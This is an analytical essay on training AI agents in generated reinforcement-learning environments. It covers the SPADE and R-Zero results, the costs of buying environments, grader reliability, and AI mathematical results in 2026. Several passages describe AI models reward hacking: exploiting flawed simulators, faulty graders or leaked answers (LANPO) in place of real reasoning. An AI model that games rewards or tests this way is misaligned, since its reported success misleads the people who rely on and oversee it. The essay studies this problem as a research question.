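SPADE estimates regret without a second agent. For each environment, the designer writes a hint meant to help without giving away the exact answer. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in average reward is the estimated regret. In a task about audio settings, for example, a hint that narrowed the search range raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65.

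This handles the coin toss well, as long as the hint doesn't reveal the result. But a hint can also supply information instead of making up for a missing skill. In a task about probing fibres, the hint revealed almost all of the right pattern and raised the average from 0 to 1. Regret also has a weight of only 0.4 in the full reward. The other 0.6 depends on whether the agent wins about 40–60% of the time, so a coin-guessing game would earn all of it.

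In the main experiment, the designer wrote games that exercise skills such as logic and spatial reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight held-out benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. Its average rose from 50.2% to 58.3%, with gains of 6 to 18 points on four groups of puzzles but only about 1 point on two mathematics competitions. Smaller models gained 5.2 and 5.7 points on average. Training the 30-billion-parameter model in 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty raised its average to 53.0%, and training it in a fixed set of environments that it had generated in advance raised its average to 51.4%.

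A second version generated simulated software tools. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0% to 54.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and from 49.0% to 52.6% on τ²-Bench. The largest gain came on the benchmark whose tasks most resemble the generated ones. The designer never saw any benchmark tasks, but it was told to create the same general kind of environment.

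These are among the best results for generated environments, because the tests differ from the training games and the comparisons include fixed sets of environments. They also fit the claim that practice should adapt to the agent. However, SPADE's designer had access to human documents and a memory of earlier environments, so timing is not the only difference between its adaptive set and the fixed set generated by the model.

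### Simulators that learn from data

A trained neural network can also act as the environment by predicting what the agent will observe after each action. The first version of Genie, from 2024, generates playable game worlds this way. Faldor and colleagues note that such work concentrated on producing levels and didn't train agents or adapt to their progress. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Güzel and colleagues that also selects which episodes to use for practice from those a learned simulator generates.

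A learned simulator could cover scenes that would be very hard to program, but its mistakes become part of the training. If objects vanish when the agent looks away, the agent may learn to remove obstacles by looking away. A system can test a generated program for consistency by running it twice, or inspect its rules, but neither check is easy with a neural network. The simulator also needs a grader for each new goal. Sutton's objection to synthetic worlds applies here too, since a network trained on recordings of the world is still much smaller than the world.

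### Loss of variety

Self-generated tasks often become repetitive. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) examined R-Zero, in which one model writes questions and another answers them. A measure of the questions' diversity fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The questions got harder mainly because they got longer, not because they required deeper reasoning. Adding a small amount of human guidance kept both length and diversity stable.

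R-Zero penalised repetition, but *R-Diverse* (2026) gives two reasons why that wasn't enough. The penalty compared only questions in the same batch, so the model could repeat them in the next one. It also compared wording, but differently worded questions can require the same reasoning, such as one about sharing apples and one about sharing coins.

This makes it harder to interpret Zhao and colleagues' report that Absolute Zero's problems became more diverse during training. They measured differences in the structure of the programs and in the answers, and both can grow while the reasoning stays the same. Chae and colleagues found that the model's word choice became more predictable during training, which usually means less exploration. It was still less predictable when the model was proposing problems than when it was solving them.

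SPADE's experiments show the problem most clearly. In the table, higher variety scores mean more distinct environments, and the last column gives the average score on the eight held-out benchmarks. Each average comes from the version's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the results for all the trained versions.

| Version | Variety | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 50.2 |
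| Full SPADE | 0.68 | 58.3 |
| Without human documents | 0.04 | 53.5 |
| Without memory of past environments | – | 53.2 |
| Without designer training or memory | 0.70 | 40.5 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | – | 53.0 |

In the full version, the designer reads passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents as starting points for its tasks. In a version without the documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, starting near step 290. That version still beat the original model, but its best score came around step 111, long before the repetition began.

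However, variety alone didn't help. The version without designer training or memory had the most varied environments, but nothing kept them at a useful difficulty. It had the worst result, nearly 10 points below the model before training. A comparison of two sets of games suggests that variety does help once the designer adapts to the agent. The set covering six skills led to an average of 58.3%, and the set covering two led to 53.7%.

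Such a loop can also fail if nothing checks which proposed problems enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) varied the rewards in a system like Absolute Zero and also removed this check. Without it, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards were. The same thing happened in an artificial language with 15 operations, so quirks of Python weren't the cause. Surprisingly, rewarding the proposer based on true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's own reward didn't depend on them.

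To keep generated problems useful, *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when practice on its problem would change the model in a similar direction to training on 32 human-written mathematics problems. This addresses the coin toss directly, because a problem that teaches nothing shouldn't push the model consistently in any direction. It also reintroduces a human choice of goal into a method meant to work without human tasks.

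### Whether generated tasks leave the human range

A Python program can describe any environment that a computer can simulate, and Faldor's team and Liu and Yu's team both cite this as an advantage of writing environments as code. But a generator trained on human text will mostly propose tasks which that text makes probable, even though code can express others.

Tasks that are new in the literal sense are easy to find, but they can still resemble familiar ones. Faldor and colleagues searched online for OMNI-EPIC's environments and didn't find the same ones, though they couldn't rule out similar environments in the model's training data. One of the environments, a bridge with gaps and moving segments, combines two familiar obstacles. Probably nobody had posed Prime Intellect's exact spa problems before either, but they are difficult versions of an ordinary booking task. Practice on such tasks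 may help an agent adapt to unfamiliar work, which would support the weak form of the claim, but it isn't obvious how it would lead to methods that no person has used.

The model that judges which tasks are interesting could narrow the range further. Silver and Sutton's objection to human judges who score ideas in advance should apply equally to a model that imitates them, since it might reject tasks whose value becomes clear only later. POET avoids this problem by having no such judge, but it can do without one because its world contains little except gaps, stumps and rough ground. A system with a much larger space of possible tasks needs some way to ignore most of them.

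Human taste may not be a permanent limit, though. Scientists also choose problems that seem interesting given what they already know, and over centuries this has led them to questions their predecessors wouldn't have understood. Faldor and colleagues hope a growing archive will do the same for a language model, since the model judges each task against earlier discoveries as well as its training. They leave this question to future research, and 200 rounds of untested proposals are too few to answer it.

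The evidence so far suggests that these systems depend on human material. SPADE needed human documents to stay varied, R-Zero needed human guidance, and human problems guide CompassPlay. Liu, Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their designer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express, though they expect larger models to raise this limit. Human documents don't confine a generator to human tasks, since a passage about physics can inspire a game that no physicist would think of. But the held-out tests couldn't detect abilities outside the human range, because they consist of mathematics competitions, coding problems, puzzles and customer requests that people designed.

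*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trains a very small model, with a million parameters, without any human text. The model learns from the output of generated programs, and a second component, the generator, learns which programs to supply. On human text, the model's error was 5.34 with the learned generator and 7.75 with random programs (lower is better). Reversing the generator's reward raised the error to 10.62, worse than an untrained model's. A generator can therefore find useful structure without learning from human writing or human ideas of what is interesting. This is still far from proposing a valuable task, and the model is too small to show whether the advantage would last at the sizes AI companies use.

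## What environment builders report about cost, grading and quality

If agents need practice in thousands of varied environments, progress depends on how fast people and machines can produce them. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell or buy environments. It is useful for understanding what limits the supply, but weak evidence about whether agents generalise.

### Prices and complaints

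For their January 2026 newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI companies and smaller model developers, nine on calls and nine in writing. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

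Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time, so the model usually has something to learn from. A success also proves that the task is possible. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, and companies have to keep buying harder ones.

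Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Quality control was also the main bottleneck on growth. Another founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. A researcher wondered how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't just asking a language model to do the work.

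Eighteen people can't represent a whole industry, and a founder who says that good environments are scarce has a commercial interest in saying so. The price range is more trustworthy, because a researcher at a model developer confirmed what the founders said. People in both groups were also concerned about reward hacking. But buyers and sellers aren't fully independent. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that this environment builder's investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. None of the interviewees gave a measurement of transfer. The closest was a founder's remark that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities.

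Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks, gave more recent figures in Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He gave a range of $50 to $10,000 per task, used $2,000 as an example price for a legal task, and said that some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 per task, one such customer would spend $100 million a month. 20VC's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026) put Mercor's revenue at $1.5 billion a year in June.

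Foody also described training the model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks, using about $500,000 of computing. Its score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. He said the gains carried over well to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, but gave no figures for it. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing, although a company can reuse them.

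### What it would take to match pre-training

Barnett and colleagues base their forecast of about 10,000 years of task time on DeepSeek-R1. They estimate that it trained on 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about six years of work without sleep or weekends. They put the computing for this stage at about $6\times10^{23}$ operations, and the pre-training budget of a leading model in 2025 at roughly a thousand times that. Scaling up in proportion gives

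$$6\ \text{years} \times \frac{6\times10^{26}}{6\times10^{23}} = 6{,}000\ \text{years}$$

which they round up to 10,000 as the likely order of magnitude.

Six thousand years is about 52.6 million hours, or 6.6 million tasks if each would take a person eight hours. At the prices in the Epoch interviews, these tasks would cost between $1.3 billion and $13 billion. A company delivering 50,000 tasks a month would need 11 years to supply them all.

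This estimate is very rough. It assumes that future models will attempt each task as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, and Barnett and colleagues say they have little data on that. With ten times as many attempts per task, a tenth as many tasks would use the same amount of computing. More importantly, the calculation estimates how many tasks would use up the available computing, which may be very different from how many would produce a general agent.

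Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, couldn't produce 6.6 million eight-hour tasks by writing them by hand. On its page for job applicants, Mechanize describes a staff of about 35, with each engineer spending roughly a week on a task. It advertises engineering salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, or about $6,000 to $8,000 in pay per task. At that rate, pay for all 6.6 million tasks would total $39 billion to $53 billion.

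Longer tasks would help. If each represented a month of human work, or 160 hours, about 330,000 would be enough. Pay for building them would come to between $2 billion and $2.6 billion, on the optimistic assumption that a month-long task takes no longer to build than the present ones.

### Few expensive tasks or many cheap ones

Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* for spending more on each task. They expected that within a year, an attempt at a difficult task would use about 500,000 tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that one AI company charged its customers, an attempt would cost $7.50 and a group of 64 attempts would cost $480. If a company used the task in five training runs, the total would be $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to save money by using a $100 task and then spend $2,400 on computing for it.

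The argument is reasonable, but the number is probably too high for most tasks, because customer prices include a profit margin and many tasks need fewer tokens. Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that the computing for a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000. Erdil and colleagues also predicted in August 2025 that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Foody's $2,000 legal tasks come close to that, but he also sells $50 tasks, so there is still a market for cheap ones.

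The argument for producing tasks cheaply is that training uses up hand-written ones too quickly. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that a typical benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to evaluate an agent but far too few to train one.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench makes coding tasks automatically. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) The project starts with 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to public software. A language model works out how to install each program, and a script runs the tests before and after the change. The project keeps a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. That leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the proposed changes.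 Another project, SWE-smith, makes more tasks by adding bugs to working programs. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

These pipelines are cheap because programmers had already written the tests for their own use. Lawyers don't publish scoring guides with their memos, so a company that wants legal tasks has to pay someone to write the guides. The cheap approach therefore suits fields where graders already exist. Its tasks still need filtering, as Yao and colleagues' results with River illustrate.

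### How a faulty environment teaches the wrong lesson

A faulty task can harm an agent's training as well as waste computing. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, draws on years of reading agents' attempts, including work on Google's Gemini models. In one example, an agent does sales work in a simulated customer database that returns records several minutes out of date when the system is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on an old record and gets a low score, so it learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, the environment returns a default value instead of an error when a request takes too long, so the agent never learns to try again.

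Lessons like these hold only in the faulty environment, so they are likely to hurt an agent's performance in unfamiliar ones. Training in many environments should weaken them if each environment has different faults, but it won't help with a fault they all share, such as neatly formatted data.

Graders can also be unfair. Mechanize describes a task that required a model to push its finished work to the project's main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed the work to that copy's main branch, but the grader checked only the original and gave the model zero. To catch such cases, Mechanize's engineers have to use many recorded attempts to explain why leading models fail each task. Each task takes a week, and most of that time is spent on this checking.

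Automated tests grade work consistently, but the agent's instructions have to spell out every detail the tests will check. A language model grader can judge a wider range of solutions, but it may give the same work different scores. Overly detailed instructions seem a particular problem for generalisation, because an agent that always gets them gets no practice working out what an unfamiliar job requires.

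### How little information a long task provides

Even a perfect grader provides very little information about a long attempt. Toby Ord explains why this matters in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, each token gives a model up to 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once the model has become good at predicting text. The information in a pass-or-fail grade depends on the success rate $p$:

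$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail grade gives the model, on average, at most 1 bit of information per attempt when it succeeds half the time, and at most 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time, the minimum success rate some buyers accept. If an attempt takes a million tokens, the model gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord thinks attempts that long are plausible for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

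Making 64 attempts at each of the 6.6 million tasks in the earlier example would produce about 420 million grades, containing at most 53 megabytes of information. On Ord's rough figures, GPT-4's pre-training text provided about 70,000 times as much.

Ord suspects that agents trained with reinforcement learning will lack breadth. He points to DeepMind's early Atari agents, for which training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Pre-training gave each new GPT model abilities that its developers hadn't expected, and he predicts that reinforcement learning will produce fewer such surprises.

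He cautions that the argument gives an upper limit on what a model could learn, rather than an estimate of what it does learn. Much internet text is also worthless, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Graders could provide more information by giving partial credit, but he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Written feedback would provide even more, but it has its own problems. *LANPO* (2025) found that comments on a model's wrong attempts helped it solve competition problems at test time. But simply adding such comments to training leaked the answers, and the model learned to exploit the leak instead of reasoning better.

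*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts Ord's count of the bits but argues that the count ignores how useful each bit is. Language models often improve noticeably within ten RL updates, which would be almost impossible in pre-training. Most of the information in text is noise because it has nothing to do with the task, whereas all of the information in the reward is about succeeding. As evidence, the essay compares RL with training a model to copy its own successful attempts. Copying provides a signal from every token, so the model should learn faster if bits per token were what mattered, but it usually does worse, as in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment.

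This explains well why reinforcement learning works, but it gives little reason to expect broad transfer. According to the essay, the method works only when the base model is already close to the required behaviour, and it improves the rewarded task while leaving others unchanged or slightly worse. The essay also suggests that pre-training may not generalise any further than reinforcement learning, and only seems to because text contains so many different tasks. Both Ord and his critic therefore imply that breadth has to come from the training tasks. If they are right, a company can't cut the variety of those tasks much without losing breadth.

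Besides the cost estimate that Patel cited, Ord calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to match the benefit of 100 times more computing when a model is used. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that such estimates rest on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

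### Can models build good environments themselves?

Supply would be less of a problem if models could build their own environments, as the systems in the previous section try to do. In September 2025, Greenblatt thought that models would struggle to do this well without people. He guessed that a new kind of environment takes human engineers a few days to build, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80% reliability, which he expected in perhaps three years. Until then, he expected models to help people build environments, with gradual benefits and no sudden jump in progress.

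Models improved at programming faster than Greenblatt had expected. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026), he forecast in April that by the end of the year they would complete half of the software tasks that take people years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He expected 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days. If this forecast is about right, models are at or near his 24-hour mark almost two years early.

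But building an environment is hard to check, because someone has to know whether the grader is right. The builders' accounts suggest that checking is now the harder part. Mechanize says people write code too slowly, so its engineers mostly direct coding agents, and it has partly automated the creation of tasks. Foody says models do much of the work of filling simulated offices with documents, but experts still have to write most tasks and graders. If Anthropic's Fable wrote the scoring criteria for its own training, he says, it might get half of them wrong, which is too much noise to train on. He makes exceptions for some coding tasks, and for weaker models that learn from a stronger model's tasks.

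Foody's company sells experts' time, so he has a reason to say this. SPADE's designer also improved the model that was writing the environments, although programs could check the answers in its games. So the best guess for late 2026 is that models can build useful environments where a program can check the result, but graders that depend on expert judgement still need people.

### Grading what nobody understands

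Harder tasks need more accurate graders. Suppose a grader passes every correct attempt but also passes 5% of wrong ones. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, about 10% of the passing attempts are wrong. If it solves the task 2% of the time, 71% are wrong, and at 0.1%, 98% are. If these errors are random, training still favours correct solutions on average, because a correct attempt is much more likely to pass. But if most of the wrong attempts that pass use the same trick, the model will mainly learn the trick.

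People usually find such errors by reading the attempts. At Mercor, reviewers and AI systems check the scores of ten attempts at a task to see whether they match what the task was meant to reward. This requires someone who can recognise a good answer. Foody argues that experts are essential because only something more capable than the model can reliably measure its mistakes. If that is strictly true, nobody will be able to write or audit a reliable grader once a model is better than every expert in a field.

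The problem is less severe where checking is easier than solving. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof that no person can follow. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. In computer security, Foody suggests having one agent attack a system while another defends it, since a successful break-in shows that the defence failed.

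Physical measurements can also grade work that nobody understands. An instrument can show that a new alloy is stronger even if no one knows why. Kourabi and Patel report that a company called Periodic Labs is building a laboratory so that experiments can provide the reward. But a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours or days. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $64,000, compared with $480 in Mechanize's estimate for software. Periodic Labs therefore plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators before running real experiments. Measurements also cover only what someone decided to measure. A strength test won't reveal that the alloy is poisonous, and a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not help a patient.

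Much other work may be nearly as hard to check as to do. Foody gives the example of a slide deck, where a grader has to allow for many good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes. Even in programming, one of Epoch's interviewees noted that many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed. The results of a long-term research plan may take years. A company can get an earlier signal by having experts write a scoring guide for the intermediate steps, but then Silver and Sutton's objection to human judges applies.

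## Results on problems no person had solved

Most AI discoveries so far come from fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, which largely removes the difficulty of grading answers. These discoveries support the strong form of the claim, but how much they support it depends on what reinforcement learning contributed to them.

### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

AlphaZero is the clearest example. In 2017, DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games. Its neural network started from random weights. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations. It trained the network to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who would win. In chess, it often gave up pieces for lasting pressure and pushed a pawn up the edge of the board toward the opponent's king. Leading grandmasters adopted these ideas.

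AlphaZero learned its style of play without instruction from human players. But people invented the games, the rules determined the result of each match, and AlphaZero trained on the same games it was tested on. It is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning with search can go beyond human knowledge in an environment where the agent has practised, but it is no evidence about other environments.

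AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. The organisers already had solutions, so the problems were new to the agent but not to people. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generated a huge number of variants, such as simpler cases, and trained on them, sometimes for days, before it proved the original. This gets around the zero-signal problem because a model that always fails at the original problem can still prove some of the easier variants. The result therefore came from further training on the problem rather than zero-shot ability. The network had also learned from text and human proofs beforehand, and people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

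### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, getting faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which one version of the official problem allows.

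OpenAI started training the model on August 28. On September 1, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers began putting groups of agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a flow that breaks down.

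After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

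The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would cost about $2 million at $15 per million tokens, the price in Mechanize's estimate. That fits the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI doesn't mention reinforcement learning in its account. The model was still in training during the run, and the agents switched to a newer version partway through, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included Navier–Stokes or the agents' attempts at it. The newer version might have been trained on related problems, as AlphaProof was, or it might have been better at mathematics in general.

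Human direction and earlier human work both played a part. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents by choosing the problems, deciding when to concentrate on one of them and passing ideas between groups. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen a possible way to break the equations using a part of them that others often overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach with the help of Anthropic's models, and by August 15 they had proved that the Euler equations break down under an outside force.

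OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Most of the public argument has been about credit. The strong form of the claim depends on how much of the method the agents had to invent, which in turn depends on what their model had already learned.

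### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

Two spaces can be the same in a loose sense or a strict one. In the loose sense, their points can be matched continuously in both directions. In the strict sense, the matching must also be smooth in both directions. The function $y=x^3$ is a matching only in the loose sense. It is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so it is continuous but not smooth there.

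An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. Michael Freedman had settled the continuous version of the question in 1982.

The hard part is proving that no smooth matching exists, since nobody can try them all. The usual method is to find an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly, and show that it differs between the two spaces. People had already done much of the preparatory work. Freedman, Gompf and colleagues wrote in *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* (2010) that topologists had known possible counterexamples for over 30 years but had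 only recently found an invariant that might detect one. That invariant came from Khovanov homology, a theory that assigns algebraic objects to knots and links.

OpenAI's lead paper also relies on Khovanov homology. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, the mathematician Kim Morrison (2026) explains that the proof follows a programme Morrison helped to develop and uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. This suggests that humans had already thought of the method, although those working on the programme hadn't been able to finish it.

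The computer-checked proof uses a different method. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes it as counting objects called nonabelian monopoles to rule out a smooth matching for one particular construction. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' result that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. It also doesn't cover the argument from Khovanov homology, which Morrison has started to formalise with help from volunteers and their AI systems.

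Neither GeekRadar nor Morrison describes how OpenAI trained the model, how many agents it ran or what people told them. So although the December result is as impressive mathematically as the Navier–Stokes result, it provides less evidence about what produced it.

### How many attempts failed

Famous successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

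TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next release, in October, contained 722 papers in 372 groups of results. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%.

Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so the use of 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes was unusual. This also weakens the explanation that the discoveries come from running thousands of agents until one gets lucky. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One agent can still try many ideas in that time, so search still plays a part.

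To credit reinforcement learning with the 9%, we would need to know how many of the same 4,000 problems the model could solve before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and computing. Given enough attempts, the base models in the pass@k studies often solved more problems than people expected. But those studies used much easier problems, so the pattern may not hold for problems this hard.

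### Unsolved but not unseen

People had posed all the best-known problems that AI solved in 2026, and had often worked on them for decades. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and also worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

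A well-known problem comes with a literature of partial results, failed approaches and guesses about what might work. A model that has read all of it starts with far more help than it would have on a question nobody had asked, and it doesn't have to decide what is worth asking. These problems belong to the last of the four degrees of novelty, but the agents still worked on them by reading, writing, running code and proving things, all of which modern models practise heavily.

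The answers were also unusually easy to grade. Lean checked the main proofs about fluids and spheres. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was even easier to check, because anyone can do it by calculation. The conjecture held that a function built from polynomials can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a function that meets this condition but sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

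The unit-distance result took more human work. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and commented on the proof. This work was feasible for one proof but would be hard to repeat for the millions of attempts that training requires.

First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, set ten research-level problems that AI agents had not seen, though the people who posed them had already solved them. Such a problem can be a better test of how an agent handles unfamiliar material than a famous conjecture. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

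### Games built to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on abstract, turn-based games designed to be new to them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), the games avoid language and rely only on "core knowledge", basic ideas such as objects and their movement that people acquire very early in life.

Designers made each game by hand. The player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal, according to ARC Prize's launch announcement (2026). An agent has to try actions, work out what they do, discover what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on increasingly hard levels. This is the same kind of challenge as AdA's hidden rules, except that the goal is hidden too.

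ARC Prize keeps some of its benchmark's games hidden so that agents can't memorise them. The 135 games are split into public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. But a company could still study the public games, generate thousands more in the same style and train an agent on them. The hidden games would then be much less novel to that agent, even if none had leaked.

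The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline on each level is the median human player. An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on that level, which helps offset a weaker score on another. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished it independently. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person can't necessarily solve them all, even though humans are often said to score 100%.

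At the launch in March 2026, the best AI systems scored 0.26%. The table's scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. The other scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
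| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. This fits the mathematical argument that an agent in an unfamiliar environment needs memory to rule things out.

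GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The model learned these rules during play, without being told them.

These scores are the best evidence so far that leading models can adapt to environments with new rules, and they have made most of the pessimism from early 2026 outdated. They are less useful for explaining why the models can adapt, because ARC Prize tested finished models. Its results don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pre-training, or the effects of broad practice from those of practice on similar games.

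Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called Astra impressive but doubted that the result would carry over to open-ended work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expected the model to do best where answers are easy to verify and said the key unknown was how robust its rule-building is. The results on open mathematical problems don't settle that, because they are also easy to verify. ARC-AGI-3's games are also small, and a person can finish one without special training. They test adaptation well but don't test discovery. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

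### Training only on what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of discovery that uses a problem people have already solved. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026), the test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

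This test is appealing because researchers already know a good answer and can grade others against it. They could check, for example, whether a theory explains the slight drift in Mercury's orbit that puzzled nineteenth-century astronomers. The system would also have to choose its own concepts, which a conjecture usually supplies.

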